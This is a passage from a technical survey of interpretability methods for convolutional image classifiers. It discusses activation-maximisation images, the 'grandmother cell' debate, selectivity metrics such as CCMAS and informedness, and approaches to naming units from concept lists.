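A hypothetical unit might output 2 for a photograph of a turtle, 2 for a diver and 5 for a turtle wearing goggles. A search for the image with the highest output could start from the turtle and add goggles, or start from the diver and add a shell. Either way it would end at the same hybrid, even if no photograph in the dataset contains it. The real unit has 9,216 inputs, and nobody has shown that it works like this, but the example shows why the image that produces the highest output may be a poor guide to how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

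### Output units are purer, with exceptions

In fc8, where each unit detects its own class, the clusters mostly showed a single concept. The clusters for the "restaurant" unit contained dining rooms by day, dining rooms at night and plates of food, and each synthetic image closely resembled the images in its cluster.

The "ostrich" unit was an exception, with clusters that included leopards and lizards. When the search started from a cluster of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it still produced images of ostriches. Even among the nine photographs that most activated an output unit, at least one usually came from another class.

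Some of this impurity is unavoidable because the validation set has only 50 ostriches. The 1,000 photographs that most activate the ostrich unit must include at least 950 from other classes, so even a perfect ostrich detector would have leopards or other non-ostriches in its clusters.

The same arithmetic applies to hidden units. A perfect dog unit could fill its list with dogs, but a perfect whippet unit's list would be mixed because there are too few whippets to fill it. A perfect underwater unit would need 20 full classes of underwater photographs. If ImageNet has fewer, the remaining places go to the photographs that excite the unit next most, even if they excite it only weakly. Bells and trucks therefore count against the underwater description only if they excite the unit much more than an average photograph does. Nguyen and colleagues also tried lists of 25 to 150 photographs, but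 the synthetic images looked no better.

### What the unit might be detecting

Nguyen and colleagues left several explanations open. The clusters may have been impure, in which case more clusters or a different search would have given separate images of turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The unit may really respond to several unrelated things. It might instead represent an abstract concept, such as being underwater, that helps to identify many classes. It might respond to a simple shape, since most of the photographs contain a circular outline a little like goggles. Or it might be part of a distributed code and have no meaning of its own.

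Some of these explanations are compatible. A unit that responds to round outlines could easily be part of a distributed code for turtles. But the amalgam and simple-shape explanations conflict. If the unit detects round outlines, the photographs that excite it share a feature not covered by the class labels, as with the "wings" unit in the on-off network. If it is an amalgam, the photographs have nothing in common except that they excite the same unit.

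To decide between them, the researchers traced each unit's output back to the pixels with two methods. Deconvolution sends the activation backwards through the layers, roughly reversing each one, and displays the resulting pixel pattern. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the unit's inputs according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until each pixel has a share.

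The deconvolution images were too noisy to show which regions mattered. The relevance maps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and automobile wheels. A detector of curved lines would produce such maps, but so would an amalgam of separate detectors for bells, heads and wheels, because a network could recognise each of them by its outline. The maps therefore show which region of the photograph the unit responds to, but not which property of that region. The segment-removal test has the same limitation.

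A better test would change one property at a time. If a plain ring on a grey background excited the unit as much as a bell, the simple shape would be the best explanation. If the ring had no effect but bells and turtles still excited the unit with their outlines hidden, the unit would look more like an amalgam. Photographs of empty water would test the underwater concept directly.

### Images from a generator network

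Soon afterwards, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-designed penalty with a second network, a generator. It had learned to turn fc6 codes back into images that resemble the original photographs. The search no longer adjusts pixels. It adjusts the code y that goes into the generator, so as to maximise

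a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the generated image and the second term, with λ = 0.005, discourages large codes. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The search can reach only images that the generator is able to draw, and most of these look fairly natural.

For hidden units, the new images often showed the same things as the multifaceted ones. Their colours and textures were more realistic, although animal faces came out badly. Units in fc6 and fc7 still seemed to blend different objects. So did those in an AlexNet that classified 205 kinds of place, even though its fifth layer had units for recognisable things such as fountains and water towers. The blends therefore don't depend on one particular penalty or on ImageNet's classes. But both methods search for the image that produces the unit's highest output, so a unit that adds up unrelated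 evidence could produce a hybrid with either method.

A generator that draws realistic pictures might also add details that the unit ignores. To check, the researchers trained three networks, each on the usual 1,000 classes plus another 1,000 made by altering the same photographs. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. The same generator as before produced images with cut-up objects, wrong colours and missing detail for the altered classes, so it evidently does not impose normal structure on everything. However, this test covered only output units, for which the researchers knew what the images should show.

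### How far synthetic images describe a unit

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reason for caution even about output units. It compared, layer by layer, how synthetic images for a class and photographs of that class activate Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an image made for the "cat" unit was about as similar to a photograph of a cat, in the activations it caused, as a photograph of an aeroplane would be.

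They also built a network whose synthetic images were plainly wrong. They added a few units, including one that distinguishes synthetic images from photographs, so that an output unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed something unrelated. Doing this throughout the output layer lowered top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but the example proves that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs.

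The same paper contains a more general proof. Even if we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, no rule for predicting its output on a new image can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the two. This is because another possible unit could share those two images and outputs but respond very differently to other images. The proof concerns the worst case, so synthetic images may still be informative about the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

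In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran a simpler check by having the network classify the synthetic images made for its output units. When the images came from two established methods, ResNet50 assigned only 29% and 21% of them to the intended class. The images excited the right unit, but they apparently also contained features that excited other output units more.

Görgün and colleagues' own method adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the output. ResNet50 labelled 99.9% of the resulting images correctly. For a hidden unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most. The method can summarise those patches more clearly, but it can't show whether they are typical of what the unit responds to. Görgün and colleagues also see a drawback in generators, because it is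 unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

What a unit seems to respond to can depend on the method used to visualise it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an image made by maximising a(x) − R(x), the unit's activation minus a penalty, partly reflects the penalty. They examined one hidden unit of DINOv3, a recent vision network, using real photographs and three methods of generating synthetic images. The photographs had no clear theme, and the three methods gave very different images, many of them only textures. When a language model looked for a shared concept in the generated images for each of 100 randomly chosen units, it found a reasonably clear one for only 28.

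More realistic images would not remove the problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that an image may have to look unnatural to be informative, for instance to expose a misleading feature that the network has learned to use. A viewer's confidence is not a safe guide either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that the network whose features people described most confidently ranked near the bottom for how well those descriptions fitted.

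### The bias of looking only at the strongest responses

Synthetic images and lists of top photographs both show a unit only at the extreme of its range, and synthetic images can push its output well beyond what any photograph in the data produces. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), one unit's highest output for any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs was 40.55, while an optimised image raised it to 72.42. An image that far outside the usual range can make a unit look stranger than it is, and the turtle with goggles may be an example.

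Looking only at the photographs that excite a unit most can make it seem more selective than it is. Suppose a unit's output averages 10 for 250 photographs of turtles and 8 for 50 photographs of bells, and both sets of outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical bell then excites the unit 80% as much as a typical turtle. But the 15th-highest output for a turtle would be about 11.5, which almost no bell would reach, so the top 15 photographs would nearly always be all turtles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the same warning about the common practice of looking at the top nine.

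*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for naming units automatically, shows the effect in real networks. For the units that seemed easiest to interpret, the names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the name. Names for colours held up better than names for objects. Part of the reason is again that a dataset with few pictures of an object soon runs out of them.

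The images that activate a unit most strongly can also show mainly one part of what it responds to. Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing levels of activation for one feature, a combination of units that a separate method had extracted. The images showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, at low levels and a tennis ball in varied surroundings at high levels. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call the feature a ball detector and miss the court. This is a single example and concerns a feature rather than a unit, but a unit's images could shift in the same way.

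Weaker responses also seem to affect the rest of the network. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), blocking the lower ranges of activation also changed a network's predictions. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco therefore divide a unit's outputs into several ranges and describe each one separately.

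Another remedy is to test a description on images from the unit's whole range of activation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that people usually judge a description only against the images that activate the unit most. This measures something close to precision (they call it recall because they treat the description as the prediction), but not the hit rate, which is how often the unit responds when the described thing is present. They propose measuring the correlation between the unit's output and the presence of the described thing across all images, and estimating it from a carefully chosen sample to limit the cost.

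A description, like a list of classes, needs to be compared with chance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that top images often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction, meaning any weighted mixture of a layer's units. Photographs from across the activation range of the "something underwater" unit would show whether bells and trucks activate it nearly as much as turtles do, or barely more than an average picture does.

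## Searching for units that detect one object class

Wu, Lin and Tang started from a unit and looked for the images that activate it, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the turtle in goggles. Other researchers have started from a category, such as cats or monarch butterflies, and searched the network for a unit that responds to every member of that category and to nothing else.

### Grandmother cells

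Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" for such a unit to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a lecture at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother, then goes on to study "grandmother cells". The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own.

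The term "grandmother cell" has stayed ambiguous between a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and a cell that responds to anyone who is a grandmother. Barwich notes that neuroscientists often mentioned the two meanings side by side. The second meaning applies in image classifiers, because the classes are kinds of things. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a stricter definition by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in which the unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else.

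Nobody can confirm that a cell in a brain meets this definition, because some untested image might also excite it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) gives the example of a human neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images, and researchers later estimated that 50 to 150 others would also have excited the neuron. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to every photograph in the training set.

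### How many units a PASCAL class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) conducted an early search for units that detect one object class in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They pointed out that if the ten images that activate a unit most strongly all show cats, we still don't know how the unit responds to other cats.

The researchers took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. They cropped the photographs to the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects, so that a unit could not score well by responding to the background. They mostly studied the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5, and kept the highest value from each unit's activation map.

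Each unit was scored by its average precision for each class. To calculate this, all the objects are ranked by the unit's output, and a threshold is lowered through the ranking. Precision is the share of objects above the threshold that belong to the class, and it is averaged over the whole range of hit rates. A grandmother cell would score 100%, and a unit that responded at random would score about the class's share of all the objects.

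For most classes, even the best units lost precision quickly as the hit rate rose. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that resembled a grandmother cell.

Agrawal and colleagues then measured how many units it took to detect each class. For each class, they trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted outputs, on all the units in a layer. They ranked the units by the size of their weights and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table shows how many units it took to reach 50% and 90% of the full layer's average precision for nine of the 20 classes.

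| Class | conv5, 50% | conv5, 90% | fc7, 50% | fc7, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 1 | 31 |
| Television | 2 | 25 | 1 | 8 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 | 2 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 1 | 40 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 6 | 40 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 5 | 40 |

In fc7, one unit reached half of the full performance for seven of the 20 classes. The other half took many more units, with the count for birds rising from one to 40. So some fc7 units carry a good deal of information about a class, but no single unit came close to full performance on any class. The counts are rough upper limits, because a unit's weight in a joint classifier is an imperfect guide to its usefulness in a small group, and a better selection method might have needed fewer units.

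In conv5, the person class came closest to having a dedicated unit, although hardly any ImageNet classes are kinds of person. The network presumably learned to respond to people because they appear in so many of the photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful conv5 units for each class and compared the lists in pairs. The lists overlapped little, though related classes shared more units. They took this as further evidence of a distributed code. But a local code with several copies of each detector would also produce lists with little overlap, so the counts in the table are better evidence.

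### What the on-off pattern keeps

In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive output with 1, left the zeros unchanged, and trained classifiers on the result. For recognising the 20 classes in whole photographs, average precision fell from 74.1% to 73.7% with fc7 and from 71.7% to 71.5% with fc6. It fell more with conv5, from 65.6% to 60.8%.

For this task, nearly all the useful information in the fully connected layers lies in which units are on. On average, about 16% of fc6 outputs and 22% of fc7 outputs were above zero. Accuracy fell more when Wu, Lin and Tang thresholded ordinary fc7 outputs for ImageNet, probably because telling 1,000 classes apart, many of them dog breeds, takes finer information than telling 20 apart.

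This result describes the pattern across a whole layer, so zero may still be a poor threshold for deciding whether a single unit is a detector. A butterfly unit in fc6, discussed below, is an example.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network's training labels did not identify the objects in the photographs.

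For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions responsible, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the researchers' cut-off for accepting a label.

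In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. In the scene network, the number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well that object distinguished one kind of scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

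Another 115 of the 256 units in that layer of the scene network did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these units might not have been fully trained, or that they represented textures or parts of objects.

The workers chose each label after seeing the images it had to fit, which makes high precision easier to achieve. More importantly, the hit rate can't be measured from the 60 strongest images. Zhou and colleagues also tested some units on 8,220 photographs in which annotators had outlined every object, and reported that many units located their objects well. But each of the six lamp units responded to a particular type of lamp, so if the category is "lamp", each will miss many lamps, even if the six together find most of them.

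### Several scores for the same unit

Gale and colleagues investigated why researchers disagreed so much about selective units. They applied several measures of selectivity to the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using only training photographs that the network classified correctly. Excluding misclassified photographs should, if anything, make the units look more selective.

The strictest measure, localist selectivity, tests for grandmother cells in their pure form. A unit passes for a class only if every photograph of that class activates it more than any photograph from outside the class.

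A graded version measures the percentage of the class's photographs that activate the unit more than any photograph from another class does, so a grandmother cell scores 100%. This is the unit's hit rate at the lowest threshold that still gives 100% precision.

Gale and colleagues measured a unit's precision by taking the 60 or 100 photographs that activate it most and finding the largest share that belongs to a single ImageNet class. They adapted this method from Zhou and colleagues.

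Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares averages. If μ_A is the unit's mean output for class A and μ_B is its mean output for all other photographs, then

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

The score is zero if the two means are equal and one if the unit responds only to class A.

The last measure, maximum informedness, comes from signal detection theory. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and maximum informedness is the unit's highest value across all classes and thresholds.

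Most of the averages below come from an earlier version of the work, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019). Precision here is calculated over the top 100 photographs.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 233 | 2,738 | 2,239 |
| Units that passed the localist test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean hit rate at 100% precision | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |
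| Mean precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Highest precision | 77% | 95% | 97% |
| Mean CCMAS | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The typical fc7 unit is close to perfectly selective when measured by CCMAS, but hardly selective at all when measured by its hit rate at 100% precision.

The fc6 unit whose 60 strongest images included 59 monarch butterflies shows how this can happen. Gale and colleagues gave it the following scores:

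| Measure | Score for monarch butterflies |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Fails |
| Precision, top 60 photographs | 98% |
| Hit rate at that threshold | 5% |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |

The unit's output for the 1,241 monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, with an average of 39.2, and was exactly zero for 72 of them. A CCMAS of 0.92 means that the average monarch excited the unit 24 times as much as the average photograph of something else. But most photographs of other things produced no output, so their average is only about 1.6 even though many thousands of them did excite the unit.

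At the threshold that gives the best informedness, the unit finds most of the monarchs, but about 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. This is partly because monarchs are rare, with 580 other photographs for every one of them. The unit doesn't respond to 72 of the monarch photographs, which limits its hit rate to 94%, so an informedness of 0.82 implies a false-alarm rate of at most 12%. Even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber hits.

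CCMAS also often gives a unit's top two classes nearly the same score. In fc7, the mean was 0.85 for a unit's best class and 0.83 for its second best. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, with 14 images. Two invented examples show that the score can also be too high or too low. A unit that responds to only one photograph would score a perfect 1.0, though it misses every other member of the class. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of one class, would score only 0.06, although a threshold would separate that class perfectly.

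Gale and colleagues concluded that the most selective hidden units had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both, and that none should be called an object detector. The highest hit rate at 100% precision for any hidden unit was 8%, for another monarch unit, in fc7.

In the 2019 paper, the mean hit rate at 100% precision was only about 5% in fc8, where training assigns each unit a class, so an fc7 unit with 8% did better than the average output unit. One of the best output units, for goldfinches, scored 8.4%, although nearly all goldfinches activated it more than most other photographs did. After softmax, which takes the scores of all the classes into account, the mean rose to about 80%. The measure is therefore so strict that a low score doesn't show that a unit has nothing to do with a class.

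### Networks that do have grandmother cells

Bowers and colleagues had earlier found many units that passed the localist test in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Some of these units responded to a single letter or word. The units appeared when the networks learned to recall a series of words, but not when the networks learned words one at a time.

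Bowers and colleagues explained this by the need to hold several items in memory at once. If each word is a pattern over many units, adding two patterns can produce a blend that might also stand for other words. Giving each word its own unit avoids this ambiguity, because two active units then mean two words. AlexNet doesn't face this problem because it has to name only one object per photograph. Gale and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the recurrent networks were also far smaller, and that size could explain the difference instead.

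The recent paper *In Search of Grandmother Cells* reports a similar result to the AlexNet search in a very different network, TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. The search found units with a selectivity of up to 0.73 on a scale from zero to one, but no grandmother cell.

### What people recognised in the synthetic images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could look at synthetic images and tell what a unit responds to. They used a generator network to make 100 images for each of 256 conv5 units, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 output units, and arranged each unit's images in a grid.

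Five or six of the 333 paid participants, recruited through Prolific, judged each grid. They had to say whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, name it simply, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". A shared colour, shape or texture did not count. The last two columns of the table cover only units for which at least 80% of the judges said yes.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Judges agreed on the object | Object matched the most activating photograph |
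|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| fc8 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Only about 63 of the 2,048 fc6 units produced images in which people reliably saw an object, which fits the blends that Nguyen and colleagues described. Even for those units, the object people saw usually differed from the one in the photograph that activated the unit most. For one conv5 unit, all the judges thought the grid of images looked like dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most did show a retriever, but the unit's best class by CCMAS was "monitor".

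Under the instructions, "no" was the correct answer for a unit that responds to repetition or rugged textures, as some units in the on-off network do. The low percentages therefore show that few fc6 units have images of a recognisable object. The remaining units may still respond to something simple.

### How much of the dispute is about the word "detector"

Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology, and they mention two possible standards. Under the strict one, only a grandmother cell counts. Under the more lenient one, a unit counts if, at some threshold, it responds to more than half of the class and most of the images that activate it belong to the class. Zhou and colleagues required only 75% precision among the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, which the butterfly unit in fc6 easily achieves.

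Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a third standard, balanced accuracy, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a scene classifier with the VGG-16 architecture, which is deeper than AlexNet, and described one of its units as an airplane detector. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, a simple threshold on this unit separated airliners and warplanes from all other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

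Gale and colleagues use informedness, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so this figure gives the airplane unit an informedness of 0.71. Their butterfly unit in fc6 has 0.82 (a balanced accuracy of 91%), and the best unit in their study, which also responds to monarchs, has 0.91 (about 95%). One group therefore called the airplane unit a detector, although it scored lower than units that Gale and colleagues refused to call detectors.

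Balanced accuracy does not account for how rare a category is. If the airplane unit misses 14.4% of airplanes and responds to 14.4% of other images, only about 1% of the images above its threshold would show an airplane, because airplanes make up just two of the 1,000 classes. The unit would be useless for finding airplanes in a large collection of photographs, but it could still help the network a great deal as one piece of evidence among many.

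The two sides disagree partly about facts as well as wording, because calling something a bus unit suggests that buses activate it most, and this can be checked. Gale and colleagues took the units in three networks with the highest score for "bus" under Network Dissection, which compares a unit's map with labelled regions. They then ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through each network, including 300 of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

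| Network | Trained on | Mean output, buses | Mean output, other images | Buses among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |

All three units responded to buses much more than to the average photograph. By chance, fewer than one of the top 100 images would have shown a bus, so 53 is far more than expected. But none of the first unit's 100 strongest images showed a bus, so its label does not describe what activates it most. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports a similar problem in another set of scene-classifier units, which respond reliably to the concepts they are named after but can also respond to many images without them.

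*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit, using units from vision and language networks. The first test took a label that described a unit well and removed it from a random half of the images it applied to, which made it too narrow. The second added the label to random images until it applied to twice as many, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

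Precision among the strongest images never penalised labels that were too broad. The difference between mean outputs, which is similar to CCMAS, often failed to penalise labels that were too narrow. Two versions of balanced accuracy each failed one of the two tests. Correlation and the area under the curve of precision against hit rate passed both tests. The latter is close to the average precision that Agrawal and colleagues used in 2014.

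### A perfect dog unit would fail as a whippet detector

Gale and colleagues compared each unit with single ImageNet classes, apart from the few units they tested on buses. This is a poor way to find units that detect larger groups. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else. As a dog detector, it has a perfect hit rate but lower precision, because it also responds to cats.

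The effect is much stronger in ImageNet. Suppose a unit outputs one for every photograph in a group, such as dogs or animals, and zero for all others, and a researcher tests it as a detector of a single class in that group. The scores below assume equal numbers of photographs per class and use the earlier counts of 118 dog classes and 398 animal classes.

| Perfect unit for | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | CCMAS | Informedness |
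|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All dogs | 100% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| All animals | 100% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 0.43 | 0.60 |

A perfect dog unit would have a higher informedness than the butterfly unit in fc6, yet more than 99% of the images that activate it would belong to classes other than the one tested. Gale and colleagues found a similar combination in their most selective units and treated it as evidence against those units being object detectors. A perfect animal unit would score even worse. The scores alone don't show whether the other images that activated Gale and colleagues' units came from related classes or from all over ImageNet.

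The same problem helps explain why their precision scores were so much lower than those of Zhou and colleagues. A Mechanical Turk worker could label 60 pictures of different breeds "dog", giving the unit a precision of 100%. If only images from one ImageNet class counted as correct, the same unit might score just a few per cent.

Agrawal and colleagues tested some larger groups, since PASCAL's dogs, cats and birds each cover several ImageNet classes. Their results are evidence against perfect units for these groups in fc7, where dogs needed 35 units and birds 40 to reach 90% of the full performance. But they did not test animals against artefacts, the broadest division in ImageNet and the one a unit in the on-off network seemed to match. A direct test would repeat the measurements of Gale and colleagues on each of the 860 WordNet groups instead of single classes, and compare the best scores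 with those for random groups of the same size.

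## Naming units from a list of concepts

Searching a network for one category at a time is slow, and it finds only the categories that somebody thought to look for. Several research groups have automated the work by comparing every unit with a long list of concepts. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of concepts, such as object names, colours or animal traits, and a collection of images with labels for the concepts in each one.
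2. Calculate how well each unit's output matches the presence of each concept.
3. Name each unit after the concept that matches it best, provided the match is good enough.
4. Test the name on new images.

A unit counts as unaligned if it matches no concept on the list, but it may match one the list leaves out. The "wings" unit in the on-off network would match nothing on a list of animals and tools, but it might match tapering outlines if the list included them. When the right concept is missing, a unit can also get the name of a narrower or neighbouring one.

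### Animal attributes in fc7

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes* (Ozeki and Okatani, 2014) compared the 4,096 units of fc7 with 85 animal attributes. The network had much the same design as AlexNet and had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The photographs came from Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with a table listing the attributes of each. The attributes include visible traits, such as stripes and hooves, and invisible ones, such as being timid or smelly.

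For each attribute, they drew two histograms of each unit's responses, one for photographs of animals with the attribute and one for the rest. They used the weighted sum before the ReLU, so negative values counted too. They scaled each histogram to an area of one and measured the overlap, s, which is 0 if a threshold can separate the two groups perfectly and 1 if the histograms are identical. They kept the unit with the smallest overlap for each attribute. Because this method doesn't look for the concept that best fits each unit, it can't measure what share of the layer's units match a concept.

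Informedness, the measure Gale and colleagues used, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It can't exceed 1 − s at any threshold, where s is the overlap, and one threshold reaches that limit if the histograms cross only once. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that used all 4,096 units. Ozeki and Okatani trained it on 40 kinds of animal and tested it on the other ten.

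| Attribute | Overlap for the best unit | Highest possible informedness | Accuracy with all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flippers | 0.277 | 0.72 | 91.7% |
| Hands | 0.286 | 0.71 | 96.1% |
| Stripes | 0.363 | 0.64 | 88.1% |
| Blue | 0.386 | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Furry | 0.501 | 0.50 | 80.4% |
| Smart | 0.752 | 0.25 | 67.5% |
| Smelly | 0.756 | 0.24 | 59.4% |
| Black | 0.774 | 0.23 | 59.3% |

Visible attributes mostly did well and invisible ones badly. Eating plankton did well despite being invisible, with an overlap of only 0.145. The dataset gives this attribute only to animals that live in water, so a unit that responds to blue or to the sea would be enough to detect it. Black did badly because the dataset assigns attributes to kinds of animal, not to single photographs. Some sheep are black, so a photograph of a white sheep counts as an example of "black".

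The unit for hands shows that a name can fit the data and still be wrong. The photographs that activated it most strongly showed primates, the only animals in the dataset with hands. Ozeki and Okatani thought it unlikely that the unit detected hands, and "primates" is the better name. If that name is correct, an ordinary fc7 unit separates primates from other animals about as well as the airplane unit of Bau, Zhu and colleagues separated airplanes from everything else. Both units have an informedness of about 0.71.

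The unit for stripes responded most to zebras, tigers, raccoons and skunks. These animals look alike in few other ways, so the unit probably responds to stripes. They also belong to different branches of WordNet, so someone with only the class labels would have called the unit unaligned.

Ozeki and Okatani picked each unit as the best of 4,096 and scored it on the same photographs used to pick it, which inflates every score. A photograph shows hardly anything about how an animal smells, yet the best unit for "smelly" still scored 0.24, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The dataset also contains only animals, so a unit that separates primates from whales might respond to bells and trucks as well.

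The two researchers also repeated the search in the other layers. The score for "hands" rose steeply towards the output, "blue" was already easy to predict in early layers, and "smart" and "smelly" were predicted poorly in every layer. No attribute became harder to predict in later layers.

### Class names and the groups above them

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, used ImageNet's own class names as the list. They studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 4,096 units, but they reported results only for the convolutional layers. For each unit they collected the 100 image patches that activated it most and counted the classes that these came from. With N patches from M classes, the class selectivity index is

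γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

The index is 1 if all the patches come from one class and 0 if each comes from a different class. About 5% of the units in the third layer were quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half the units scored above 0.6, so their 100 patches came from at most 40 classes. For one in five units in that layer, the patches came from fewer than 20 classes.

This index depends on the number of classes and ignores how they are related. A perfect dog unit whose 100 patches were drawn evenly from ImageNet's 118 dog classes would cover about 68 of them and score 0.32. A perfect animal unit, with 398 classes to draw from, would score 0.12, and a unit whose patches came at random from all 1,000 classes would score about 0.05, so the index hardly distinguishes these two units.

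Rafegas and colleagues drew two word clouds for each unit they displayed, one with the class names and one that also included the broader WordNet groups above them. For a unit that responds to 60 breeds of dog, the first cloud would show many small breed names, and the second would also show a large "dog". They suggested using the clouds to find units for general concepts that several classes share, but they only gave examples and did not count such units.

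*SemanticLens* (2025), a newer tool for describing what a network's units respond to, counts units per parent category, such as animal or vehicle. The count shows how much of a layer deals with animals, but not whether any single unit responds to animals in general, because 100 units that each respond to one breed add as much to the total as 100 general animal units.

Class names also don't describe properties that many classes share, such as colour. Rafegas and colleagues built a second index for colour and found that about 20% of units were colour-selective even in the deeper convolutional layers. A unit that responds to many kinds of red things would have a long, mixed list of classes and a low class selectivity index, although "red" describes it well.

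### Labels from two million categories

A longer list of concepts is less likely to leave out the right one. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues used a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023). They trained a ResNet to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. They then tried to name the 64 units in its last hidden layer, which is fully connected, like fc7.

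The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which annotators have listed the objects in each picture. A program linked each object to the Wikipedia category of the same name. For each unit, the researchers then took these steps, shown here with the numbers for unit 1:

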